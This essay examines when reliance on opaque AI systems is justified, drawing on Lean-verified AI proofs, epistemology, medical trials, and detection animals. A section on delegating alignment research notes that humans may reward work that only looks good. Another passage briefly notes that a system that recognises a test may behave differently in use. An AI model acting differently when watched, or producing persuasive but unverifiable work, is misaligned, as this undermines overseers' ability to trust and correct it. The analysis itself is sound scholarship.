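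A proof in Lean is a computer file in which every step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if even one breaks the rules. If one line states that the square of every even number is even, another that 6 is even, and a third concludes that 6² is even, the kernel only has to check that the third line follows from the other two. It does not matter why or how someone came up with the third line, so the same program can check a proof by a student, a professor or an AI system.

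The kernel checks the proof the model outputs, not how the model found it. People who accept the result rely on the kernel, which they can read and test, and hardly at all on the model. This check is better than any available for a dog, and it would work just as well if the model were usually wrong.

But people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes it in Lean with a faulty definition that counts every odd number as prime. The statement is then trivial, because any even number greater than 2 is 1 plus another odd number. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but nobody would have proved Goldbach's conjecture.

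A much larger proof in November 2026 shows how people deal with this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

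A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

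Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't evidence of an error.

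In other cases an AI system writes an ordinary paper and a Lean proof of the same theorem. The Lean proof can be valid even when the paper's argument is wrong, though readers may assume that it confirms the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. The model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

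Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between paper and Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September the company announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and is proved differently. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper have to check it themselves.

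### What has happened to the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and just one had a formal proof.

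By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expected some of those without Lean proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

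Three withdrawals out of 722 do not give an error rate of 0.4%, because nobody had examined all the others. The errors also aren't independent, since one wrong sign invalidated three papers. For now, the manuscripts without Lean proofs belong with the million legal documents, because experts can check them only slowly and a few at a time. Once somebody writes a faithful Lean proof of a manuscript's main theorem, that theorem moves to the top row of the table.

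At least one of the most important results has held up. The model claimed to have proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof within two weeks. They found that it combined well-known ideas in a surprising way. Alpöge's later proof of the full hypothesis also implies the weaker one.

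Other results have been formally checked but little understood by people. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, and told him the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

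OpenAI asked five physicists to assess a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They checked that the formal statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the proof. This division of labour seems reasonable for establishing whether the theorem is true, but it is less satisfying for mathematicians who wanted to learn why.

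### Delegating research that people cannot judge

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is a harder example. Some people hope AI systems will do much of it. John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that this will fail by default, because people can't reliably delegate intellectual work that they understand too poorly to judge.

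Wentworth, an alignment researcher, starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert cannot convince her that the request makes no sense. Wentworth thinks a better expert would not help much, because the main obstacle is the client's ignorance. She also knows too little to tell a real expert from a confident fraud, so she may hire the wrong person. Similarly, people who train a model by rewarding good alignment research may end up rewarding work that only looks good to them.

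Relying on an AI system for a task we can't check can go wrong even if the system isn't deceptive. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model produces the sort of text that usually follows such a question on the internet. A researcher inspects the model's workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The researcher's boss concludes that they can trust the answer, but the answer had nothing to do with whether people would be happy with the results. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, and he thinks people will often fail to notice them and so can't learn by trial and error.

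The usual reply is that checking work is easier than doing it. A reviewer commenting below the essay points out that people can understand many ideas they could not have come up with. Otherwise, the reviewer argues, someone who solved alignment could not convince anybody else, and open debate would hardly ever favour the better idea. Others note that no single person could design every part of a smartphone, but the head of the company can see whether it makes calls.

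Wentworth has answered that delegation usually works because the product is standardised, or because other experts can tell when an expert is doing badly. His uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for a custom app to keep track of customers and got a mess. But as one critic pointed out, his uncle could tell that the app was slow and full of bugs without knowing how to program.

The critics are right about tasks with an agreed test, which sometimes take far less time to check than to do. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis ran from early October to mid-November. Two independent programs then accepted the finished proof in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). But mathematicians had known for more than a century exactly what they wanted to prove. Nobody has a formal statement of "this AI system will do what people intend" that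 a program could check a proof against, and writing one would require much of the understanding that Wentworth says the client lacks.

The reviewer's point about open debate is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show that experts can reject a persuasive bad idea before somebody acts on it. It suggests only that they can often recognise a good idea, given time and the chance to test it. The reviewer accepts part of this. An AI system could learn to give explanations that people find useful, but we would have to assume they stay reliable on alignment questions, where we can't easily test them. The reviewer still thinks delegation could help if people moved one step at a time, with strong safeguards that do not yet exist.

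Alignment research also includes many tasks, which don't all belong in the same row of the table. Researchers can hide a fault in a model and see whether a new tool finds it, much as examiners hide explosives to test dogs. They can also measure whether a training method reduces a bad behaviour in today's models. But they can't observe in time whether the method will still work on a far more capable system. Assisted judging, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a person, might make more of this work checkable. Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial understanding would help. This seems right whichever side is correct about how much people can delegate today.

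### Which cases the dog argument covers

The dog argument is most useful where people can count a system's errors but can't check each answer before acting on it. Examples include tumours that a biopsy will confirm later, documents that lawyers can check only by sample, and risk scores. For risk scores, though, the record justifies a policy for many patients without showing that any one patient's score was right. Where people can confirm every answer immediately and with little effort, as with the factors of a number or formal proofs, they hardly need the argument.

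It does not cover questions that no observation will settle in time. For those questions, premise 3 is missing because nobody has shown that the system is reliable at that task. A defender could reply that a good record on checkable tasks is evidence about uncheckable ones. We reason this way about dogs. If a dog finds hidden drugs in well-run blind tests, we can reasonably think it can also smell traces of them in an empty car, because both tasks use the same nose on the same smell.

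For an AI system, the two tasks may have much less in common. A model that proves theorems has produced arguments that pass a strict check. If its developers then ask it whether a safety plan will work, they have no such check, and a wrong answer may look the same to them as a right one.

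## Whether reliability is enough without reasons

When people can count a system's errors, they can find out how reliable it is. Premise 2 adds that they don't also need to know why the system gives its answers in order to rely on it. Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this claim since the 1970s, mostly without computers in mind.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the process that caused it, a theory philosophers call process reliabilism. Conee and Feldman, who reject the theory, summarize it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from "a process that reliably leads to true beliefs". Seeing, remembering and careful reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false ones. The believer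 doesn't have to know anything about the process. A child who sees a cat in the garden is justified in believing it is there, although she has never heard of a retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that the theory leaves the required success rate vague, except that it must be well above half.

If Goldman is right, premise 2 follows fairly easily. An officer who believes a suitcase contains drugs because a reliable dog sat down beside it has a justified belief, and so does a doctor who believes a reliable network's output.

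Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that such powers do or don't exist. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, with no image or sensation accompanying the belief. The belief is true, but BonJour thinks it is not justified, because Norman has no idea where it came from.

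Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is in much the same position. Without his knowledge, a surgeon has implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but he has never wondered why he has such thoughts or checked them against a thermometer. Mattey (2002) explains in *Externalism and the Truth Connection* that Lehrer's view rests on the distinction between having correct information and knowing that it is correct. Truetemp has the information but could not say why he believes it.

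Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by which list its source is on. Clairvoyance resembles powers that most people have put on the unreliable list, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even after BonJour has told them that Norman is never wrong. This explains why people react as they do, but it doesn't show that their reaction is correct. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, which rules out a surgeon's implant but not eyesight.

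A dog's handler doesn't need either reply, because he is in a better position than Norman or Truetemp. Suppose his dog found 19 of 20 hidden samples in double-blind tests and alerted at only two of 100 blank spots. If someone asks why he thinks there are drugs in a suitcase, he can cite these results as a reason to believe the dog, even if he doesn't know how smell works. If Norman had written down a hundred of his hunches and checked them against the newspapers, he would have had a similar reason, and BonJour's objection would have been much weaker.

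The two stories therefore count against the view that reliability justifies a belief even when nobody has evidence of it. Premise 2 does not depend on that view. It is the claim that *demonstrated* reliability justifies relying on a dog, and a person who has seen the demonstration has evidence that Norman lacks. Mattey also describes Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal knowledge", which consists in responding correctly to the world, and "reflective knowledge", which requires some view of why one's responses are likely to be correct. The distinction fits this case almost literally, since the dog has animal knowledge and the handler can get reflective knowledge from the dog's test results.

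The stories are more of a problem for extending the dog argument to answers that nobody can check. Even if an AI system were always right about whether a safety plan will work, its users would be in Norman's position. A strict reliabilist might call their beliefs justified, but the users would have no reason to think so.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, such as models of how an epidemic spreads. A simulation can involve more steps than anyone could examine in a lifetime, so scientists could hardly ever believe a result if they had to examine every step first. Durán and Formanek hold that scientists are justified in believing the result if the simulation is a reliable process. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that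 the next one will be good too, but a lucky one from a bad machine does not.

Goldman does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they used to check a simulation. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start by placing people at random. If there is a pattern in the random numbers the program generates, the results may be wrong even if everything else works well. Researchers therefore need reasons to trust both the generator and the test they used on it. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, but their requirement makes the scientists more like the dog's handler than like Norman.

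They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program correctly solves its equations and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successes and failures of the methods used
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence on its own because it can be idiosyncratic

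Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argued that the reliability of an opaque medical system gives doctors a reason to believe its results but does not settle what they should do. For example, a system may correctly predict that chemotherapy would give a patient six more months, and the patient may still prefer to go without it.

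In later work the track record becomes a smaller part of the theory. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) sorts the indicators of reliability into three groups: technical performance, including accuracy and how well the system handles unfamiliar data; fit with established scientific concepts and theories; and whether scientific communities have debated, tested and replicated the system's results. The same groups apply to dogs. Certification scores measure performance, research on odours connects the dog's behaviour with known chemistry, and national standards and court cases expose its record to criticism. The ADE 651 would have failed on fit with established science before anyone tested it, because no known physics would let an unpowered aerial find explosives at a distance.

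Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network's area under the curve was 0.954, almost as high as that of the system that identified patients' sex from their retinas. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result did not come from overfitting.

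Durán denies that this network is reliable. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the curve of someone's mouth. High accuracy on the photographs therefore does not justify believing that a particular man is a criminal.

This seems right about the network, but a defender of premise 2 could reject the network on its record alone. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly. If the network had learned to detect smiles, testers could show this by trying it on new photographs in which everyone had the same expression. Background knowledge was still useful because it gave critics a reason to distrust the impressive result and look for the flaw.

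Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises a more general doubt, that a system's internal features may be essential to its reliability. An engineer who certifies a bridge, for instance, considers the steel as well as how many lorries have crossed safely. Computational reliabilists can reply that verification already involves examining the inside of a program. This reply is good for a simulation whose equations somebody wrote down, but weaker for a neural network, because engineers can verify that the program multiplies and adds correctly without finding out whether the network has learned the right pattern.

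The theory is also of limited help when a doctor and a system disagree. Suppose a radiologist sees a tumour where the system reports none. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that advice to defer to the more reliable of the two does not resolve the disagreement if nobody has established which one that is. Another of BonJour's clairvoyants, Samantha, believes that the President is in New York despite evidence that he is elsewhere. She is right, but it seems irresponsible of her to ignore the evidence. A doctor who dismissed clear signs of cancer because a system with no relevant record reported no tumour would be making a similar mistake.

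One response is to measure the doctor and the system together, as one should with a dog and its handler. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, count it as evidence of reliability if the pair has made fewer errors than either would have made alone. They acknowledge that the measure is relative, so a poor doctor with a poor system could pass while still being wrong most of the time. It also describes only past cases in which someone has since learned the right answer, so a radiologist can't use it to decide whether she or the system is right when they disagree about a new scan.

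### The same answer has many success rates

According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), the chance that a belief based on a model's output is true equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". It is hard to say which set is relevant. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, credits Goldman himself with noticing it first.

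Conee and Feldman describe a woman called Smith who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. Her belief that it is a maple came from seeing something, which is a fairly reliable process. It also came from recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable, and from identifying a tree behind a solid object, the window, which people are generally bad at. All these descriptions are true of the same event. A reliabilist needs a general rule for which description determines whether Smith's belief is justified, and can't just pick the one that gives the desired verdict. Conee and Feldman examine rules based on common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects of finding one that works are "worse than bleak".

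The problem matters in practice when people rely on AI. Suppose a network classifies a mole on the sole of a woman's foot as harmless. She is 34 and took the photograph with her phone. The developers have these (invented) test results:

| Kind of case | Cases tested | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moles | 10,000 | 9,400 | 94% |
| Moles photographed with a phone | 2,000 | 1,760 | 88% |
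| Moles on the sole of the foot | 150 | 111 | 74% |
| Moles on the sole, photographed with a phone, in patients under 40 | 6 | 5 | 83% |

Her case belongs in every row. The advertised figure would probably be 94%, but that comes mostly from moles unlike hers. The last row fits her case best but gives the least precise estimate, because with five successes in six the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 36% to over 99%. If the developers kept adding details, the class would eventually contain only her, and the network's success rate in it would be either 0% or 100%, but nobody would know which.

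Statisticians call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023) says in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that it arises because an individual belongs to several classes and the evidence may differ between them. Payk's alert at Barritt's car, for example, belonged both with his faultless certification test and with his much less impressive alerts in the field. The court had to decide how much each record mattered, and it could not have worked that out from the theory that reliable processes justify beliefs.

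The generality problem affects more than the dog argument. Kampa reports a suggestion that every major theory of justification faces it, and explanations don't avoid it. If the network classifies a mole as harmless and gives its regular border as the reason, the doctor still has to ask how often explanations like this one are right about moles like this one.

The developers can also manage the problem without solving it, by deciding before testing which features might affect the errors and collecting enough cases of each kind. The 74% for soles would then be a good reason to send the woman to a dermatologist, even if it isn't exactly the right number for her. Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is easier to handle across many predictions than for a single person. For example, developers who can't determine one patient's true risk may be able to check that the network's risk estimates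 are accurate for phone photographs, soles and many other overlapping groups.

But someone has to choose the groups. Dermatologists who knew that the network used the colour of the surrounding skin would test it separately on light and dark skin. Without any knowledge of how it works, they would have to guess which differences matter, and they might never test the one that does. Knowing something about how a system works can therefore help people decide which part of its record applies, even if the record is what justifies relying on it.

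### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers a better-developed parallel than dogs do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain, and are right to. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) quotes his description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors may know that patients who take a drug recover more often than those who don't, without knowing how the drug works or having a theory that would have predicted the result. They prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane explained its main effect in 1971, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies moods.

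Randomised trials can justify using a drug even when nobody knows what it does inside the body. Researchers decide by chance which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, so that the groups should be similar in every other way, including ways nobody has thought of. If clearly more patients then recover in the group that got the drug, the drug very probably caused the difference.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when doctors rely on a mechanism instead. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives, and many prescribed them. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been able to suppress, and randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported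 the deaths in 1991, after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed roughly one patient in twenty who would otherwise have survived those ten months, and most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Doctors had a plausible explanation of why the treatment should work, and it misled them. This strongly supports London's view that people should prefer a count of outcomes to a plausible explanation.

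CAST also shows a risk of relying on track records. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so if the researchers had counted only heartbeats, they would have reported an excellent result. An AI system can likewise have a good record at something that is only close to what people want. One study can show that a network matches radiologists' labels, but it would take another to show that patients live longer when hospitals use it. Developers have usually done the first kind of study, so if we take London's parallel seriously, most systems need more evidence than they have.

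Ratti and Zuchowski call the comparison between drugs and AI systems a "generative" analogy, meaning that it suggests a way of doing research and does not predict a result. We know from medicine that trials can manage our ignorance about drugs, so it is reasonable to hope that comparable tests could do the same for AI systems, though any particular system might still fail them. The dog's sense of smell can be used in the same modest way, as a reason to run double-blind tests on AI systems, and this use of the analogy is hard to object to.

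Still, pharmacologists have a good reason to keep studying mechanisms after a trial has succeeded. A trial shows what happened to the patients in it, and doctors have to treat other people. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, works only after a liver enzyme has converted it into its active form. Some people inherit a version of the enzyme that does this badly, and they are more common in East Asia than in Europe. A doctor who knows this has a reason to doubt that a trial on Europeans will apply to a patient in Taipei, even if nobody has run a trial there.

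The same is true of AI systems. In an example that Ratti and Zuchowski take from Thomas Grote and Timo Freiesleben, a system learns to recognise COVID-19 partly from loss of smell. New variants of the virus cause this symptom less often, so the system gets worse. Doctors could have predicted this only if they had known that the system used the symptom. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. That may have worked well in the hospital that supplied the data, but a doctor who knew about it would be wary of using the model in a hospital where priests visit every patient.

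London could answer that mechanisms are as likely to mislead here as they were in CAST, and that hospitals should run a new test in each new setting. Where they can do this, he is right. A well-run trial on the patients in question deserves more trust than an argument about enzymes or priests. But hospitals can't run a trial for every kind of patient, and some differences matter before anybody has thought to test for them. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, say it is unclear how to judge when the evidence from testing is sufficient and diverse enough for people to trust a model. Knowing something about the mechanism gives testers an idea of what evidence is missing. The less people can test a system in the conditions where they will use it, the more they need this knowledge.

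### Human reasoning is opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues also defend opaque systems in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), arguing that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another. A judge who refuses bail can say she thought the man would flee, but she cannot describe what happened in her brain, and her explanation may leave out a prejudice she doesn't know she has. We usually accept such explanations, which refer to beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues think we should not expect a fundamentally different kind from machines.

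Abgrall and colleagues report the same argument about doctors. An intensive-care specialist decides whom to admit partly by intuition, and uses paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. On this argument, opacity alone is not a reason to avoid relying on something, because hospital care already depends on judgments and tools that doctors can't fully explain.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that opacity always rules out reliance. It does not show that people should rely equally on a machine and a doctor with the same test score. We know much more about doctors than their scores. They have passed many different examinations, they can usually tell when a case is strange, and they make the kinds of mistakes that other people have made before and learned to look for. A network with the same score on 4,000 mammograms might make mistakes that no radiologist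 would make and that nobody would be watching for.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply to Zerilli and colleagues in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency* (2022). They argue that in some kinds of situation people should require more transparency from algorithms than from humans, and they apply this to automated transport. If a driver misses a stop sign and says she was looking at her phone, everyone knows what she should do differently. Suppose a self-driving car misses a stop sign because somebody has put stickers on the sign. We could say that the car "believed" it was seeing a speed-limit sign. This has the same form as a human explanation, but it doesn't help the engineers, who have to find out why the stickers had this effect before it happens in every other car with the same software.

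The example gives developers a good reason to study their systems, but it less clearly gives passengers a reason not to ride in the car. If the company had tested the car on enough damaged and altered signs, and the car had far fewer accidents than human drivers, a passenger could reasonably prefer it while the engineers were still working on the problem with stickers. Two further questions are whether regulators should require developers to understand a system before releasing it, and what a defendant is owed when a judge uses one.

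It is also fair to ask for more evidence from a system that can provide more. Engineers can rerun an algorithm a thousand times in minutes, changing only the defendant's age, which nobody can do with a judge because she would remember the case. A double standard would be unreasonable if it required machines to meet a condition that neither they nor people could meet, but demanding tests that are easy to run on a machine and impossible to run on a human makes good use of the available evidence.

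### Pigeons that can recognise cancer

Premise 2 sounds plausible when the animal is a dog at an airport, but less so when it is a pigeon. For *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Richard Levenson and colleagues showed pigeons magnified images of breast tissue and gave them food for pecking the correct one of two coloured buttons, one for benign tissue and one for malignant. On the first day the birds were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. About two weeks later they were right about 85% of the time, and they did nearly as well on images they had never seen. The combined answers of four birds were right 99% of the time.

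In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (2022), Ramón Alvarado uses pigeons to argue against premise 2. He disputes Geoffrey Hinton's advice that "we should stop training radiologists" because networks would soon do the job better. Alvarado asks us to suppose that pigeons had every advantage claimed for the networks, including being cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. He argues that we would still not have sufficient reason to trust pigeons as Hinton wants us to trust networks. If so, accuracy and low cost are not sufficient reasons to trust networks either.

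Many people will share the intuition, but its cause is hard to identify. Goldman's mental lists suggest one possibility. Dogs have long been on most people's list of reliable detectors and pigeons have not, so the idea of a pigeon reading a biopsy may seem absurd for reasons unrelated to evidence. People do rely on unusual animals in medicine when the animals have good records. In Tanzania, the organisation APOPO trains giant pouched rats to sniff sputum samples for tuberculosis. When the rats pick out samples that clinics had found negative, a laboratory retests those samples and finds patients the clinics had missed.

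The rats don't replace the laboratory, though, and this may be what Alvarado's example really shows. It seems sensible to let pigeons look at slides after a pathologist has finished, and to send back any on which they disagree. But it seems reckless to dismiss the pathologists, because if the birds then began to make mistakes, there would soon be nobody left who could notice. A radiologist also does more than sort images into two groups. She may see a broken rib while looking for a tumour, or realise that someone has sent her the wrong patient's scan. A record of sorting images correctly is a reason to rely on pigeons or networks for that task, but Hinton's conclusion was about the whole profession.

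Alvarado also argues, without relying on intuitions about birds, that nobody has yet shown deep networks to be as reliable as a medical device needs to be, and that there are fundamental obstacles to showing this. This is an objection to premise 3, and its strength depends on the system and on how well people have tested it.

The pigeons show why the testing has to be specific. They also learned to find the tiny calcium deposits in mammograms that can be a sign of cancer. Levenson and colleagues then tried them on suspicious masses, which radiologists also find hard to classify. The birds eventually learned the right answers for the training images, but they did no better than chance on new ones, so they had apparently memorised the pictures. A hospital that knew only about the 99% would have had little reason to expect this. The researchers discovered the failure by showing the birds new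 mammograms, without finding out how a pigeon recognises cancer.

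## What a record of past success can prove

Premise 3 is that some AI systems have demonstrated their reliability, as good detection dogs have. A record of past success can demonstrate this only if it is long enough and its cases resemble the ones the system will be used on next.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose an AI system reads 300 X-rays without a mistake. Its failure rate may still be above zero, since a system that fails once in a thousand cases would usually read 300 correctly. But we can ask how high the failure rate could be before a perfect score would be surprisingly lucky.

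If the system fails each trial with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a result with a probability below 5% as too lucky to assume. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open is then the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

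p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 perfect trials the rate could still be as high as 1%, and it takes about three million to show that it is below one in a million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A dog that ignores all ten blank spots in a certification test might still alert falsely at a quarter of all blank spots. That figure comes from solving the equation exactly, because the rule is too rough for so few trials.

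The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 X-rays are ten pictures each of 30 patients, and the system makes the same mistake on every picture of a given patient, there are only 30 independent trials, and the system could be failing on nearly 10% of patients. The number of systems tested also matters. A system with a failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 trials. If a developer tests twenty such systems and advertises only the one that passes, its perfect score is almost no evidence that it is more reliable than the others.

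The rule also assumes that the tests match the conditions of use and that the system stays the same. Strictly, the count of trials must restart after a software update, unless the developers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently in use. Finally, someone has to score the trials correctly, rather than attributing every alert on an empty car to a lingering smell.

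### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's critical systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a piece of software meets this standard would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or ten thousand computers running side by side about 34 years.

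Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody can establish such extreme reliability by testing. They also considered a popular way around the problem, having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Versions that failed independently would very rarely fail together, but in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Engineers would have to show that their own versions fail independently, which would take about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

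Faster computers let engineers run billions of hours in simulation, but engineers then need evidence that the simulation matches real flights, including the rare conditions in which software fails. Aviation regulators therefore also look at how engineers specified, designed and checked the software. Premise 2 is weakest here, because no achievable record would be long enough.

Most uses of AI don't need a record this long. Radiologists miss far more than one cancer in a billion, and a few thousand well-chosen cases can show whether a system misses fewer. How long the record needs to be depends on how much harm each failure does and how often people will use the system. Frequency matters because even a failure rate of one in a million produces a thousand failures in a billion uses.

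### Good records that misled people

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used software to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. After thousands of rounds of trial and error, the circuit did so almost perfectly. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) reports that when Thompson examined it, he found that several components had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit didn't work without them. This was because it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. It failed completely when he copied the layout onto other components or even changed the temperature of the room.

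Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use. Thompson could have run thousands more trials on the same components at the same temperature, and by the rule of three, each additional success would have lowered the upper limit on the failure rate. But those trials would not have shown him how the system would perform with other components or at other temperatures.

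In the 1990s, researchers used records from pneumonia patients to predict who was at low risk and could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical method, as Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. But another program, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Nautilus, the hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that serious complications were rare. The case became famous because using this pattern to decide who could go home could have killed people. Caruana and colleagues thought the neural networks had surely learned it too.

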